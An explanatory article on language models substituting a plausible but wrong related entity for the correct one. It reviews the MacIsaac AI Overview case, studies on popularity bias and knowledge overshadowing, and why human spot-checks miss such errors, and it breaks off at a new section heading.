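# Plausible-neighbour substitution errors in AI outputs and why human spot-checks miss them

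## What is a plausible-neighbour substitution error?

A plausible-neighbour substitution error occurs when a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers a question with a real person, place, work or code that is close to the right one but wrong. For example, when asked who directed a film, the model might name a different, better-known director. The wrong item is called the neighbour. People usually review AI output by reading it, and a neighbour reads much like a correct answer.

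In December 2025 the leaders of the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was arranging there. MacIsaac was told they had read a false claim online that he had convictions related to internet luring and sexual assault. The claim came from an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes from web pages and shows above the ordinary search results. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the overview had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation apologised in a letter and blamed "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". Google amended the results, but its spokesperson spoke only generally of features that "misinterpret web content or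 miss some context".

A reader would have noticed little odd in such a summary. The fiddler's name was right, and the convictions were real, though they belonged to another man from the same part of Canada. Anyone who searched for them would probably have found genuine news articles about a MacIsaac. To catch the mistake, a reader would have had to compare details that separate the two men, such as first name or home town, and readers do that only after they start to doubt. MacIsaac said of the organisers that "Locals had believed the information," as quoted by Godin in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*.

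The exact wording of the overview is alleged rather than proven. MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, asking for at least $1.5 million. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) quotes his statement of claim, which alleges that, according to the overview, he had received a sentence for "sexual assault and internet luring" and a 20-year listing as a sex offender. He also alleges that community members saw this and complained, that the overview's design was defective, and that Google did not contact him to apologise. His accounts of the apology differ, as The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports him saying that Google had apologised. Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026)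 reports that he ended the suit on 29 July 2026 with a notice of discontinuance that gave no reason, and that no court tested the claims.

The Regional Court of Munich did rule on a similar mix-up, issuing a temporary injunction against Google after AI Overviews tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court believed the software had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

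### The definition and its edges

A plausible-neighbour substitution error occurs when a model replaces the correct item with a real item of the same kind that is close to it in meaning, name or context.

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "Chicago" as an example of a wrong answer to the question of where he was born. This is a substitution error because Chicago is a real city that many texts mention together with Obama. "Port Obama, Hawaii" would be an invention because no such place exists. "Ulaanbaatar" would be a random wrong answer because the city exists but has no particular tie to Obama or Honolulu. A biography that covers Obama's schooling and presidency but never mentions his birthplace has an omission.

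These errors call for different checks. An existence check, which tests whether the item is real, catches Port Obama but misses Chicago and Ulaanbaatar. A reader with a vague idea of Obama's life would reject Ulaanbaatar anyway. To catch Chicago, the reader needs an identity check, which tests whether the item is the one asked for and requires knowing the answer or looking it up.

The definition has no sharp boundary because closeness is a matter of degree. Cheang and colleagues also describe a model that has no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston and completes a sentence about her birthplace with "Portland". Nothing connects her to Portland, so the answer is nearer to a random error. But Portland is a believable birthplace for someone with an English name, and a reader who has never heard of Johnston has no more reason to doubt it than to doubt the correct answer. An error can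 therefore look like a neighbour to a reader even if it isn't close to the correct answer by any measure of how the two relate.

The definition is also loose about what gets swapped. In the Obama example, the model gives the wrong city, while in the MacIsaac case, the overview had the right man but gave him someone else's criminal record. The MacIsaac case still fits the definition because the record is real, belongs to a neighbour, and is the kind of thing a biography contains. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) studied this form of error in *AmbigDocs*. They gave models sets of documents about different people with the same name, asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated, and found that the models often merged facts about separate people. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) explains that names are hard in general, since "Obama" can refer to Barack or Michelle, while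 "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. A program that relies on surnames alone will sometimes merge different people.

*What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of drug names, examined 70 answers in which models had treated fictitious drugs as real. In 31% of them every claim traced back to real drugs, in 21% none did, and 47% contained both sorts. These errors are not substitutions in the strict sense, because there was no correct drug for a neighbour to displace. But they show that one short answer can mix invented material with material borrowed from real neighbours, which makes any tidy count of error types a little artificial.

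### Other names for overlapping things

"Plausible-neighbour substitution" is not a standard term, and published classifications of hallucination (the usual word for false output from a language model) do not isolate it. *HAD* (2025) separates a "fabricated entity", which has no basis in the world, from a "factual recall error", a wrong fact that stems from a failure to recall the right one. But Chicago and Ulaanbaatar would both be recall errors, and confusion between two individuals falls under another heading, "factual inference error". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives Thomas Edison as inventor of the telephone as an example of an "entity-error hallucination", and lists the blending of facts from different contexts separately as "conflation of facts". Edison for Alexander Graham Bell is a clear substitution, but the category would also include any other wrong name. Totals for categories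 like these therefore don't show how many errors are substitutions.

Several other terms name a cause. Popularity bias is a pull towards well-known items. Knowledge overshadowing, a term from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), occurs when more common knowledge suppresses less common knowledge. Cheang and colleagues use "associated hallucination" for a false answer that rests on a strong learned link with the subject of the question. Each of these can produce a substitution, but also other errors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. He is real and closely tied to the country, but he is a politician, so the answer is of the wrong kind and an attentive reader would probably notice.

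Other terms describe the result. In the trade press, Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, uses "entity conflation" for true facts that add up to a false answer about someone. *Phantom Merge* (2026) deals with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps and look things up on the way. An agent might choose one hotel and then describe it with a feature it saw only in another hotel's listing. The paper distinguishes this from "pure hallucination", in which the claim has no identifiable source and contradicts nothing the agent observed about its choice. But its definition is wider than substitution, because it also covers a user's wish that the agent reports as a fact and some plain contradictions of the evidence.

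*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies wrong answers by whether the model could have answered correctly. A "semantic illusion" is a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly when it is rephrased, or even when it is asked again in the same words. A "confabulation" is a wrong answer that, on the paper's hypothesis, comes from absent or inaccessible memory. Substitutions can be of either kind. A model may give Chicago although it can also produce Honolulu, or it may name a famous director because it has no usable record of the right one.

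### Probabilities, confidence and popularity

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one token, and repeats. The simplest procedure, greedy search, always adds the most probable token. Suppose that after "Barack Obama was born in the city of" a model assigned 0.5 to Chicago and 0.4 to Honolulu. Greedy search would print Chicago, although the correct answer, Honolulu, was almost as probable.

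No step in this procedure compares the answer with a record of Obama's birth. The probabilities come from training, when developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. Words that often appear near Obama's name in that text can become more probable after his name, whatever the reason they appeared there. Systems such as AI Overviews also give the model web pages before it writes. These pages supply facts that training may have missed, but the model still picks its words one token at a time, and the pages may be about two men with the same surname.

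Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compute it as the average over the tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $P(g_i \mid g_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the text before it. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, its confidence is 0.8. This means an 80% chance of being true only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80% of its answers with that score are correct. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

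Popularity is how well known an item is. How often the item occurred in a model's training text should be what matters, but companies rarely publish that text, so researchers use stand-ins. Ni and colleagues count the language editions of Wikipedia that have a page for the item. Cheang and colleagues use the average monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The two measures can differ. For example, an actor in a current scandal may draw many views but have pages in only a few languages. Zhang and colleagues avoided the need for stand-ins in part of their work by training models on text they created, which let them set the frequencies.

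Co-occurrence is how often two items appear in the same document. Ni and colleagues measure it by counting the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. They describe two mistakes that show how co-occurrence differs from popularity. A model that does not know who directed a film may name a better-known director, who may have had nothing to do with it. Or it may name the film's producer, who need not be famous but appears in the same documents. The count does not record why two names appear together, so a high co-occurrence can support a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

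### Spot-checks and the two claims

A spot-check is a human review of a sample of outputs, usually done by reading them without looking up every fact. Error prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that contain an error, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices. If 5 answers in a sample of 100 are wrong and the reviewer marks 2 of them, the prevalence is 5% and the catch rate is 40%. The reviewer knows only about those 2 and may well report that 2% of the answers were wrong.

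Two claims make substitution errors look especially troublesome for this kind of review. The first is that models tend to substitute well-known neighbours. The most direct support comes from Ni and colleagues, who compared six models' wrong answers with the correct ones and found that the wrong answers tended to be more popular or to co-occur more often with the subject of the question. Those models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Random guessing also has to be ruled out as an explanation, because when the correct answer is obscure, most of the alternatives are better known. The MacIsaac case does not support the claim, since the neighbour was the less famous man.

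The other claim is that people notice these errors less often than other errors. The cancelled concert does not establish this, because the organisers were not reviewing anything, and nobody knows whether they would have noticed an invented offence or a garbled date in the same summary. A low catch rate for substitutions would not establish it either, because readers miss errors of every kind. To test the claim, researchers have to put substitutions and other kinds of error into comparable text, give it to comparable readers, and count how many of each they catch.

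## Are a model's wrong answers usually more famous than the right ones?

A model's wrong answers are sometimes more famous than the right ones, but not as a rule. When researchers asked several models where basketball players were born, most of the wrong cities were better known than the right ones. When they asked ChatGPT who directed certain films, the typical wrong director was much more obscure than the right one. Multiple-choice tests also give mixed results, and in the test with the newest models, the models made fewer errors when a wrong option was famous.

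### Models recall rare facts less well

It is well established that models answer more accurately about well-known things. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues counted how often the people, places and things in two standard question sets appeared in a large body of training text, and Mallen and colleagues did similar work with Wikipedia page views. Ni and colleagues summarize both studies as showing that models are more likely to be right when the necessary knowledge appears more often in the text.

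*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) extended this to 38 models, testing them on scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve as models grew larger or the topic became more frequent in the training data. Larger models improved mainly on less-cited work. Size and frequency together explained about 60% of the variation in recall among the 16 models used to fit the curve.

More recent models still do worse on obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. An automatic checker split each text into roughly 25 to 30 facts and looked for support in the subject's Wikipedia page. It found support for 74 to 88% of GPT-5's facts about the most viewed subjects, depending on the category, and 50 to 63% for the least viewed. Part of that gap probably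 comes from the method, because an obscure river often has a short page that may leave out true facts about it. When Braslavski and colleagues added pages from a Wikipedia search, the ranges changed to 66 to 76% for the most viewed subjects and 53 to 62% for the least viewed, and the gap for rivers fell from 24 percentage points to 13.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce the fact when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a name and had it supply the name by completing the sentence or answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed for 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact, two of which ran backwards from the answer to the subject. A fact counted as known only if the model got all four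 right more than half of the time. When they answered without reasoning first, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed this test for 25 to 33% of the facts.

That standard is strict, so these models get far fewer than a quarter of ordinary questions of this kind wrong. But rarity does matter. Frontier models had stored only a few percentage points fewer rare facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning first let the models recover 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not give directly.

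Models now rarely get a question completely wrong. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) tested them on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources differ. The three strongest models gave none of the accepted answers on only 2.19 to 2.65% of the questions. Having several accepted answers makes a question easier to pass, though, and the models often gave only some of the accounts. Developers have released stronger models since then. Such scores measure only how often a model is wrong, and a reviewer also needs to know which wrong answers it gives.

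### What models say instead

*FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 facts without giving them any documents and sorted the wrong answers by type, which gives a rough idea of how many errors are confusions between similar things. In 34% of the wrong answers, the model confused related entities, such as two with similar names. Another 28% were swapped dates, such as a date of death in place of a date of birth, and 24% were wrong numbers. These shares depend heavily on the questions, since a quarter of the facts were dates and another quarter were quantities. The categories don't show whether the wrong entity was better known than the right one.

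Ni and colleagues compared the popularity of models' wrong answers with that of the right ones. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five smaller open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models had to name the director of each of 10,964 films, the performer of each of 2,157 songs, and the birth city of each of 13,309 basketball players. For ChatGPT, about 40 to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the question set, and 20 to 40% appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer did. For the other five models, the ranges were 44 to 79% and 5 to 47%.

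The figures differ greatly between kinds of question, which these ranges don't show. The table covers the questions that ChatGPT got wrong and measures popularity in Wikipedia language editions.

| Question | ChatGPT's accuracy | Median popularity of the right answer | Median popularity of the wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film? | 94% | 21 | 5 |
| Who performed the song? | 72% | 31.5 | 39 |
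| Where was the player born? | 35% | 75 | 186 |

The typical wrong city had more than twice as many language editions as the right one. The typical wrong singer was slightly better known than the right one, and the typical wrong director was far less known. Some of those directors may not exist, and made-up names would pull the median down. Ni and colleagues did not separate real names from made-up ones, and in a later experiment they gave a popularity of zero to any name they could not find.

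ChatGPT also repeated its wrong answers much more often for birthplaces. Only 13% of its wrong cities were distinct, against roughly 80% of its wrong directors and singers. Any list of birthplaces will contain repeats, but a figure this low suggests the model kept defaulting to the same well-known cities.

Ni and colleagues suggest that models lean towards popular answers more strongly where they know less, since accuracy was lowest on birthplaces. The film results fit this poorly. Llama-3-8B named the right director for 71.5% of the films and Qwen2.5-7B for only 21%, yet the share of wrong answers that were more popular than the right one was almost the same, at 55.7% and 56.1%. The kind of answer may matter more than how much the model knows, since a large city has a page in many languages and most film directors have pages in few.

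The film results also show that many wrong answers are not neighbours in any measurable sense. For the five open models, only 5 to 10% of the wrong directors shared more documents with the film than the right director did. For four of those models, the median wrong director shared none. So few of these errors can come from naming the film's producer instead of its director.

### How much would chance produce?

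To rule out random guessing, these shares need a chance level. Ni and colleagues report none, but their accuracy figures allow a rough check.

Suppose that a model which does not know an answer picks at random from all the right answers in the question set. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy. A share $1-a$ of its picks will be right answers to questions that it failed. These are about as popular as the answer it missed, so at most half of them will be more popular. The remaining share $a$ will be right answers to questions that it passed. These tend to be more popular, and in the extreme case all of them would be. If we ignore the few picks that happen to be correct, the share of wrong answers that are more popular than the truth can therefore be at most

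$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

For the birthplace questions this gives the following ceilings.

| Model | Accuracy | Most that random picks could produce | Wrong answers more popular than the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 57% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10% | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 52% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8% | 54% | 79% |

On the birthplace questions, all five models exceed the ceiling by at least 12 points, so their wrong answers do lean towards famous cities. On the film and song questions, nine of the ten results (five models on two question sets) fall below the ceiling. In three of the ten, fewer than half of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. The evidence that models prefer popular answers therefore comes mostly from the birthplace questions.

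The verdict depends on what counts as chance. If a model picked at random from every town in the world, nearly all its picks would be obscure, and it would be remarkable if even 50% of its wrong answers were more famous than the right ones. But a sensible person guessing a player's birthplace would name a big city, because more people are born in big cities. When that guess was wrong, it would nearly always be better known than the right answer. Good guessing would therefore produce a lean towards famous cities, which need not mean that the model favours fame itself. The effect on a reviewer is the same either way, because the wrong answer is also a likely one.

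### Confidence in popular wrong answers

The models were often overconfident. ChatGPT gave the right birthplace for 35% of the players, but its average confidence across all its answers was 79%. Qwen2.5-7B named the right director for 21% of the films, and its average confidence was 75%.

Ni and colleagues also examined whether models are more confident in wrong answers that are more popular or that co-occur more with the subject. They used partial rank correlations, which show how closely two rankings agree when other measures are held constant. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For films and songs, confidence in a wrong answer rose with co-occurrence in all six models, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.66. ChatGPT had the highest values. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the relation was no weaker with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts)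 than with 7 billion.

The relation with popularity itself was less consistent. For films it was positive in the five open models, at 0.19 to 0.31, and negative in ChatGPT, at −0.11. For songs it ranged from about zero to 0.21. Birthplaces were the only question set where wrong answers were clearly more famous than chance would produce, yet neither popularity nor co-occurrence was much related to confidence there in the three models that Ni and colleagues analysed. They suggest that nearly all the wrong cities were so famous that a little more fame made no difference, and that players and cities appear together too rarely for co-occurrence to vary much.

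Right answers usually had even higher co-occurrence than wrong ones, so Ni and colleagues could use co-occurrence to correct a model's confidence.

### The popularity of the subject

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) report a result that seems to contradict all this. They studied Llama-2-7B's errors on facts it could state correctly when the question was phrased differently. They sorted 200 errors by hand into wrong entities, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies, then grouped them by the number of views the subject's Wikipedia page received in a year. The number of wrong entities was nearly constant, at 26 to 28 in each of four groups ranging from under 10,000 views to over a million.

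But Jiang and colleagues measured the popularity of the subject in the question, not of the answer, so their result doesn't show how famous the wrong answers were. They found only that this model was about as likely to name a wrong entity for an obscure subject as for a famous one. The sample was also small, with about 50 errors in each group.

Figures from Cheang and colleagues imply that answers the model had learned to associate strongly with the subject made up about 1% of wrong answers for the least popular subjects and about 29% for the most popular. A model must be trained on a good deal of text about someone before it can confuse them with their associates.

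### Multiple-choice questions with popular wrong options

Open questions let the model answer with anything, which makes a chance level hard to define. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the researcher decides how popular the wrong options are. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used them to build the PopMCQ benchmark in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. The right answer to one of its questions is Marie de' Medici. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model, chose Marguerite of Valois, whose popularity score is almost three times as high. Both women were wives of Henry IV of France, which makes Marguerite a plausible neighbour.

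PopMCQ contains 12,210 questions from four older collections. For each question, GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers, and Abdallah and colleagues scored every option by its Wikipedia page views. They then made six versions of each question, each with its three wrong options chosen in a different way. The accuracies below are averages over the four collections and 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

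| Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three at random | 42.5% |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Three in steps of popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% |
| The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Three that are less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
| One very popular and two obscure, with "none of the above" as the right answer | 14.5% |

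Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically favour popular wrong options. Their headline figure is that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time when all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. This figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The model got 68.9% of these questions wrong, but every wrong option available to it was more popular than the right one, so a model guessing at random would also make only "popular" errors. The same design largely explains the strong negative correlation the paper reports between being right and choosing a popular option.

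A fairer measure is the change in accuracy. If fame draws models towards wrong answers, they should do worse when the wrong options become more famous. Instead, the 22 models' average accuracy rose slightly, from 42.5% with random options to 43.8% with the most popular ones. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B rose from 44.9% to 45.5% and Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0% to 42.0%. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge such rises and explain that a very famous option may fit the question badly and be easy to rule out, while a random one may fit it better.

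This comparison also has weaknesses. Most of the right answers are obscure, so even random wrong options are often more popular than the right answer, and the most popular wrong options may be only slightly more popular than the random ones. The contrast between random and less popular wrong options is also diluted, because Abdallah and colleagues used random options when a question had too few suitable candidates.

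Larger models did lose accuracy. On MuSiQue, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% with the most popular ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. Drops of this size on 874 questions are unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper also reports that Claude chose one of the two most popular options in 50.5% of the questions with popular wrong options. The right answer was always the least popular of the four, so this figure and Claude's 58.7% accuracy cannot both be correct, because together they make 109.2%. The figures for Gemini and o1-mini also add up to more than 100%. Until someone explains this, the drops are weak evidence that popular options mislead large models.

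Abdallah and colleagues also argue from questions that a model can answer without any options. Five small models gave 1,529 right answers without options. When the same models were given those questions with the most popular wrong options, they got only 52% right, so they often went wrong on facts they could recall. But the paper gives no figure for the same questions with random options, so the drop in accuracy could come from the multiple-choice format rather than the popularity of the wrong options.

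The paper also finds that 29% of the errors made when the wrong options were popular disappeared when the wrong options were less popular than the correct answer. Average accuracy was about the same in both versions, so about as many questions must have been answered correctly with the popular wrong options but incorrectly with the less popular ones.

The "none of the above" version comes closest to isolating the effect of fame, because all the named options are wrong. In the paper's breakdown, models chose the correct "none of the above" only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. If they had spread their wrong choices evenly over the three names, each name would have received about 30%. The effect of fame is therefore small compared with the models' very strong tendency to pick one of the names when all three are wrong.

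### Newer models choosing between two scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a clear chance level on newer models. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each with less and with more reasoning, for eight settings in all. They paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the last fact rules out Einstein.

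Across 2,925 such questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini with less reasoning to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The wrong scientist was more famous than the right one in 61.3% of the questions, by a score that combines page views, page length and external links. If fame made no difference, about 61% of the errors would fall on those questions. The actual share was lower in all eight settings, between 44.6% and 57.1%.

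The error rates show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose wrongly in 8.2% of the questions where the wrong scientist was more famous, and in 13.5% of the others. For Claude with less reasoning, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%. In one of the ten questions answered wrongly in all eight settings, the right answer was Jennifer Doudna and the wrong one was Frances Arnold. Both are Nobel laureates, so the right answer was well known too.

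A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people. Every model has learned that Einstein won the prize, which rules him out, but the fact that rules out an obscure chemist may appear on only a few web pages. In line with this, models in all eight settings made more errors when they lacked the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than when they lacked the matching fact about the right one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from links between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university, rather than from a general preference for famous names.

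Their test supplies both names, though, so it cannot show what happens with open questions. There the model has to come up with a name itself, and fame could affect which names it considers. The studies also measure fame differently, and Braslavski and colleagues found that such measures are not interchangeable. English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters.

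The four models Hu and colleagues tested are the newest in these comparisons, but developers have since released stronger ones. The lean towards famous cities appeared on the open questions, which researchers asked only of models from 2023 and 2024. It is uncertain whether the strongest models of late 2026 would show the same lean on the questions they still get wrong.

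## Why does a model choose the neighbour when it has seen the right answer?

A model can choose the neighbour because the common answer starts with such a large advantage that the details in the question do not outweigh it. Suppose that someone asks who directed a little-known film and mentions its year and lead actor. The model is torn between two directors. The details fit the right one eight times as well as the famous one, but the famous one appears 20 times as often in the training text, and the model starts from that ratio. The final odds are

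$$\frac{P(\text{famous})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{20}{1} \times \frac{1}{8} = 2.5$$

This gives the famous director about 71% of the probability and the right one about 29%, so greedy search would print the famous name. The details would have to favour the right director by more than 20 to 1 to change the answer.

These numbers are invented, and a model does not do this sum as a separate step. The sum follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a starting estimate with evidence, so any mistake must lie in the numbers that go into it. The 20 may be too high, because how often a name occurs in text differs from how often it is the answer to such a question. Or the 8 may be too low. A film's title is normally enough to identify its director, so a model that made full use of its training text would favour the right director by thousands to one. Researchers have proposed explanations that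 differ mainly in which number is wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation, that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. That helps explain why an unsure model names anyone at all, but not why it names this particular director.

### Knowledge overshadowing

In knowledge overshadowing, common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) that this occurs even when every statement in a model's training text is true. In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how often it happens.

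A prompt can be divided into a part it shares with other questions and a part that distinguishes it from them. Given the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", a model answered Kim Jong Un. Only "singer" distinguishes this prompt from a question about a politician, which could use the other six words equally well. If the training text links those six words to Kim far more often than to any singer, the model may answer as if "singer" were missing.

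Zhang and colleagues relate the error rate to three quantities. Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of training statements that lead to the common answer divided by the number that lead to the rare one. Relative length, $L$, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part, which is 7/1 = 7 in the example. Model size, $S$, is the number of parameters. The error rate itself is

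$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{prompt with the rare detail})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{prompt with the common detail})}$$

The denominator measures how well the model learned the common statement. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the prompts where that answer is right and to 45% of those where it is wrong, $R$ is 0.5.

To control all three quantities, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. They varied $P$ from 2 to 100 and $L$ up to 100, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. In each case $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

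$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters and the terms with a subscript $c$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, raising $P$ from 2 to 20 adds as much to the error rate as raising it from 20 to 200.

The law must break down somewhere, because a straight line keeps rising and a probability cannot exceed 1. The example of the two directors suggests how this happens. If the famous director has a starting advantage of $P$ to 1 and the details always favour the right one by 8 to 1, the famous one's probability is $P/(P+8)$. That is 20% when $P$ is 2, 38% at 5, 56% at 10, 76% at 25 and 93% at 100. With $P$ on a logarithmic scale, this is close to a straight line at first and then flattens. A growing starting advantage with a fixed weight on the details would therefore produce roughly the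 pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. In their data, however, the distinguishing part settles the answer completely, so the models made errors because they gave it too little weight.

Zhang and colleagues then trained existing models further, or fine-tuned them, on artificial facts in ordinary English. In one example, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and all six questions began with the same words. The models tended to answer Dubai whatever the event was. The law fitted to the random strings predicted the error rates on such tasks with an average relative error of 8%, or about 4 percentage points if the true rate was 50%.

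The proposed theoretical explanation is that models over-generalise from common statements. It is supported by an upper limit on a model's error for the common statements, which falls as $P$ and $L$ grow. One term in the limit is $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2m}$, where $m$ is the number of common statements and $\delta$ sets the limit's confidence level. This fits the experiments, but the limit covers only the common statements, and learning these well does not by itself imply that a model gets the rare ones wrong.

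### Does the law hold for large models?

The experiments differ greatly from the training of a deployed model. They used 11,800 random-string examples and 1,980 examples for each English task, and the models went through them about 40 times. A commercial model learns from trillions of tokens, where the same fact appears in many wordings, so nobody knows what $P$ is for a real question. Zhang and colleagues call this an open problem.

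They came closest with OLMo-7B, a model whose developers published its training text. They asked it for lists and counted how often the relevant groups appeared in that text. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are prominent in AI but are men. When they asked for famous homosexual marriages, it included Barack and Michelle Obama. The more common group appeared in the text about four times as often as the other in the marriage example, and 22 times as often in a similar example about male nurses. But these are five chosen prompts, with no error rate to compare with the law.

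For larger models there are only single examples. DeepSeek-V3 attributed *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, so this is a clear substitution. Zhang and colleagues did vary $L$ with GPT-4o. They asked how likely a dead cat was to be alive after being put in Schrödinger's box. GPT-4o's answer was 0% when the question was short and 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead".

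The effect of model size is the part of the law that transfers least obviously. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models and suggest that these models compress their training data more strongly, which merges rare statements into common patterns. But *Predictable Confabulations* found that larger models recall less-cited papers better. These findings can both be true if a larger model learns more rare facts and also follows common patterns more strongly, but then we cannot predict from the law alone whether it will make more substitutions overall.

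### Removing the starting advantage

If the starting advantage causes the error, one remedy is to estimate it and take it out. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoDA, does this while the model writes. It computes the probabilities of the next token from the full prompt, then hides one word of the prompt and computes them again. Suppose the question is "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?" If the likely answers hardly change when "African" disappears, the model was probably ignoring that word. CoDA hides the words in turn until it finds one like this. It then scores each plausible next token $y$ by

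$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ the prompt without the ignored word. It leaves out tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability, because very unlikely tokens could otherwise get high scores. Tokens that become plausible only with the full prompt get a separate adjustment in their favour.

In the example of the two directors, the famous one leads by 20 to 1 when the details are hidden and by 2.5 to 1 when they are included. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing these odds, and 2.5/20 is 1/8, so the right director now leads by 8 to 1, which is the lead the details supported.

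CoDA raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 41% to 65% on questions about when artificial events took place, and from 21% to 47% on the random strings. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help with the event questions. NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a passage in which the answer has been deliberately altered. On that test, CoDA raised accuracy from 8.5% to only 26.8%.

CoDA removes the common answer's starting advantage even when that answer is right, which could lower accuracy. The changes on five general tests were small, with accuracy rising slightly on three and falling by 1.8 and 1.5 points on the other two. Zhang and colleagues found that CoDA helps less as $P$ and $L$ grow and overshadowing gets stronger. It also needs the model's token probabilities and several extra passes over the prompt, and they tested it only on two small models from 2023.

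### Shortcuts from associated words

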